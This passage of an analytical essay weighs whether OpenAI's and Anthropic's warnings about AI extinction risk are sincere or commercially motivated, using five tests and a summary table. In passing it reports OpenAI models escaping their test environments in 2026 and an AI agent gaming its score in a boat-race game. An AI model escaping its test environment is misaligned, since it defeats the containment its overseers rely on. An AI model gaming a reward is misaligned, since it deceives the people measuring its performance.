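AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, calls the warnings a distraction and compares them to the tobacco industry's tactics. In 1953 cigarette companies facing evidence of harm decided to call for more research, and many industries copied them. AlgorithmWatch argues that AI executives have found a new method, talking about much larger dangers in the future. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and the European Union's AI Act. That March, Elon Musk and others called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of the executives who signed the call went on to observe one. By September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was repeating the AI companies' warning about extinction, and moments later praised the voluntary rules they had written in America.

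Many people without a product to sell shared the concern. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

AlgorithmWatch's history has some gaps. Altman and Amodei did not sign the March letter, which asked for a halt to the kind of work their companies were doing. The AI Act passed in 2024 with rules for existing uses such as hiring and lending. The Commission later moved to weaken it, but Birhane and colleagues say the industry argued for this as a way to "simplify" the law, an argument unrelated to extinction.

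*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, critiques the charge step by step. In one version of the charge, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. Each step needs its own evidence. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the first step, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear.

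The effect of risk warnings on ordinary people is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophe, others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its ability to cause present harm did not fall and stayed higher than their rating for catastrophe.

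One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe expected the impact of present harms to be 0.42 points smaller on a ten-point scale. The difference was of borderline statistical significance and disappeared in the larger third experiment.

People can worry about both extinction and discrimination, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, and hours spent on one are not available for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than hearing the same warning for years.

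### The five tests

The table applies the five tests to each charge and shows whether the evidence supports the charge ("for") or counts against it ("against").

| Charge | Different messages to different audiences | Timing | Warnings before a commercial motive | Sacrifice | Others with the same incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: advertising | Against | Against | Against | Unclear | Against |
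| OpenAI: burdening rivals | Against | Against | Against | Unclear | Against |
| OpenAI: distraction | For | Unclear | Against | Unclear | Against |
| Anthropic: advertising | Mixed | Unclear | Against | Mixed | Against |
| Anthropic: burdening rivals | Against | Unclear | Against | Mixed | Against |
| Anthropic: distraction | Against | Unclear | Against | Unclear | Against |

OpenAI fits the distraction charge better than the others. In May 2023 it asked for strong oversight of superintelligence and lighter treatment of weaker systems, which included everything it was selling. Documents that *Time* published the following month show it had also been lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act. More recently, Platformer reports, it backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harm if it had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.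 A company would ask for these things if it hoped governments would overlook its current products, or if it sincerely thought superintelligence was the only danger worth regulating. In the second case, though, it would have less reason to want the liability protection.

The timing of OpenAI's statements only partly fits the distraction charge. Its warnings in 2023 came while European officials were finishing the AI Act. But in March 2025, when states were considering hundreds of bills, OpenAI talked about China instead of catastrophe. It was also raising $40 billion that month, its largest funding round at the time. That it was quietest about danger then is good evidence that it didn't rely on fear to attract investors.

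OpenAI's record on legislation is evidence against the idea that it warns of risks to burden its rivals. It asked for licences when Congress was unlikely to require them, then opposed California's first safety bill and argued against requiring federal approval. A company trying to keep small rivals out would have fought for at least one of these measures.

Altman also warned about AI before he had an AI company. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a second post a few weeks later, he called for governments to regulate it and hoped the rules would slow down the bad guys and speed up the good ones. He may already have been thinking about starting a laboratory, since he was discussing one with Musk by May. But he did not yet have a product to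 advertise, rivals to burden with regulation, or any harm of his own to hide.

The old post is weaker evidence of what Altman believes now. In April 2026, after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric". Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, found this hard to accept from someone who had spent a decade warning about AI.

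OpenAI has made some sacrifices, including pausing training twice in 2026. Both pauses followed incidents in which its models got out of their test environments, so even an insincere company might have paused to calm regulators and customers.

Large technology companies that could profit from the same warnings mostly don't give them. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Microsoft sells access to closed models and can afford almost any compliance cost, so if fear sold AI or kept competitors out, we would expect him to spread it. Meta is a weaker test of whether warnings are meant to burden rivals, because it gave its models away, but it had as much use for a distraction as anyone. Even AlgorithmWatch remarks that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. One exception is Microsoft's chief technology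 officer, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The overall pattern counts equally against the charges facing Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders were also giving warnings before they started the company. Amodei made statements in 2013 and 2017, and Clark recalls a blog post that the two of them published at OpenAI in December 2016. It included a recording of an AI system learning to steer a boat in a video game. Instead of finishing the race, the boat went round in circles and kept catching fire, because this earned more points. Clark writes that Amodei loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem".

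Anthropic has told different audiences different things, but the differences don't match most of the charges against it. The bill it privately showed Congress was milder than its public warnings, and its video for potential shareholders focused on customers and products. With Mythos, however, it used the same claim about hacking both to warn the public and to sell access to selected partners.

The charge that risk warnings distract from present harms doesn't fit Anthropic well. In his 2025 speech about mysterious creatures, Clark also told the public to force AI companies to share data about jobs and to monitor their products' effects on mental health and child safety. He risked little by inviting these demands, but they did draw attention to present harms.

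Anthropic's warnings did not fade after it raised the money. Two weeks after its shares began trading, Kaplan was still discussing how to limit the pace of development. But two weeks is a short time, and Anthropic will need more money, so the evidence on timing could change.

The test of sacrifice gives the most mixed result. Anthropic gave up nothing by proposing a pause, and the restricted release of Mythos brought it publicity and premium prices. But SB 53 imposed costs on Anthropic that it had helped to spare smaller competitors. The company has also lost official favour. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* (Jones, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Amodei was meeting administration officials to repair the relationship. The dispute with the Pentagon came later, and in June 2026 the administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model.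 Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings caused this restriction, but it is a foreseeable response to a company's warnings that its models are dangerous.

### Sincere and useful at once

The charge that risk warnings are advertising holds up best, because warnings can advertise a product even if executives believe them and legislators ignore them. Anthropic's descriptions of danger are often also descriptions of what Claude can do, and with Mythos the danger was part of what Anthropic was selling. This supports criticism of how Anthropic presents its warnings and what it gains from them, but it doesn't show that Anthropic invented the danger to make sales. Even the weaker charge is doubtful for OpenAI, given how its sales chief talks about fear.

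The charge that American AI companies use risk warnings to burden their rivals holds up mainly as a worry about the burden on open models. It is still plausible that OpenAI uses its warnings to distract from other harms, but nobody has shown that they changed which harms legislators dealt with.

After Sacks's attack, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", based on his long experience of judging what companies tell him. Albergotti also reports an objection from Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety. Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried, but called the company hypocritical because it benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can work on while it builds the technology.

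When warning about AI risk is good for business, it is hard to tell whether an executive does it out of belief or self-interest. Suppose that one executive cares enough about warning the public to give up $50 million of profit for it, and another doesn't care at all. Both will give a warning that would raise profit by $30 million, but only the first will give one that would lower it by $30 million. An unprofitable warning is therefore much stronger evidence than a profitable one that the executive cares about warning the public.

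A loss is also strong evidence of sincerity only if the executive expected it. Clark found Sacks's attack perplexing, which suggests that he hadn't expected his speech to anger the White House, so the trouble it caused is weak evidence of his sincerity. Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* three months later, just after his visit to repair relations, so he must have known that another warning could annoy officials. But Anthropic was about to raise $30 billion, and if the essay pleased investors more than it annoyed the administration, an executive who didn't believe it could have published it too.

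A warning reveals more about the speaker's motives if it would displease investors, customers and officials. Hubinger gave such a warning when he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, but he is a researcher there, and the dispute is about executives' motives.
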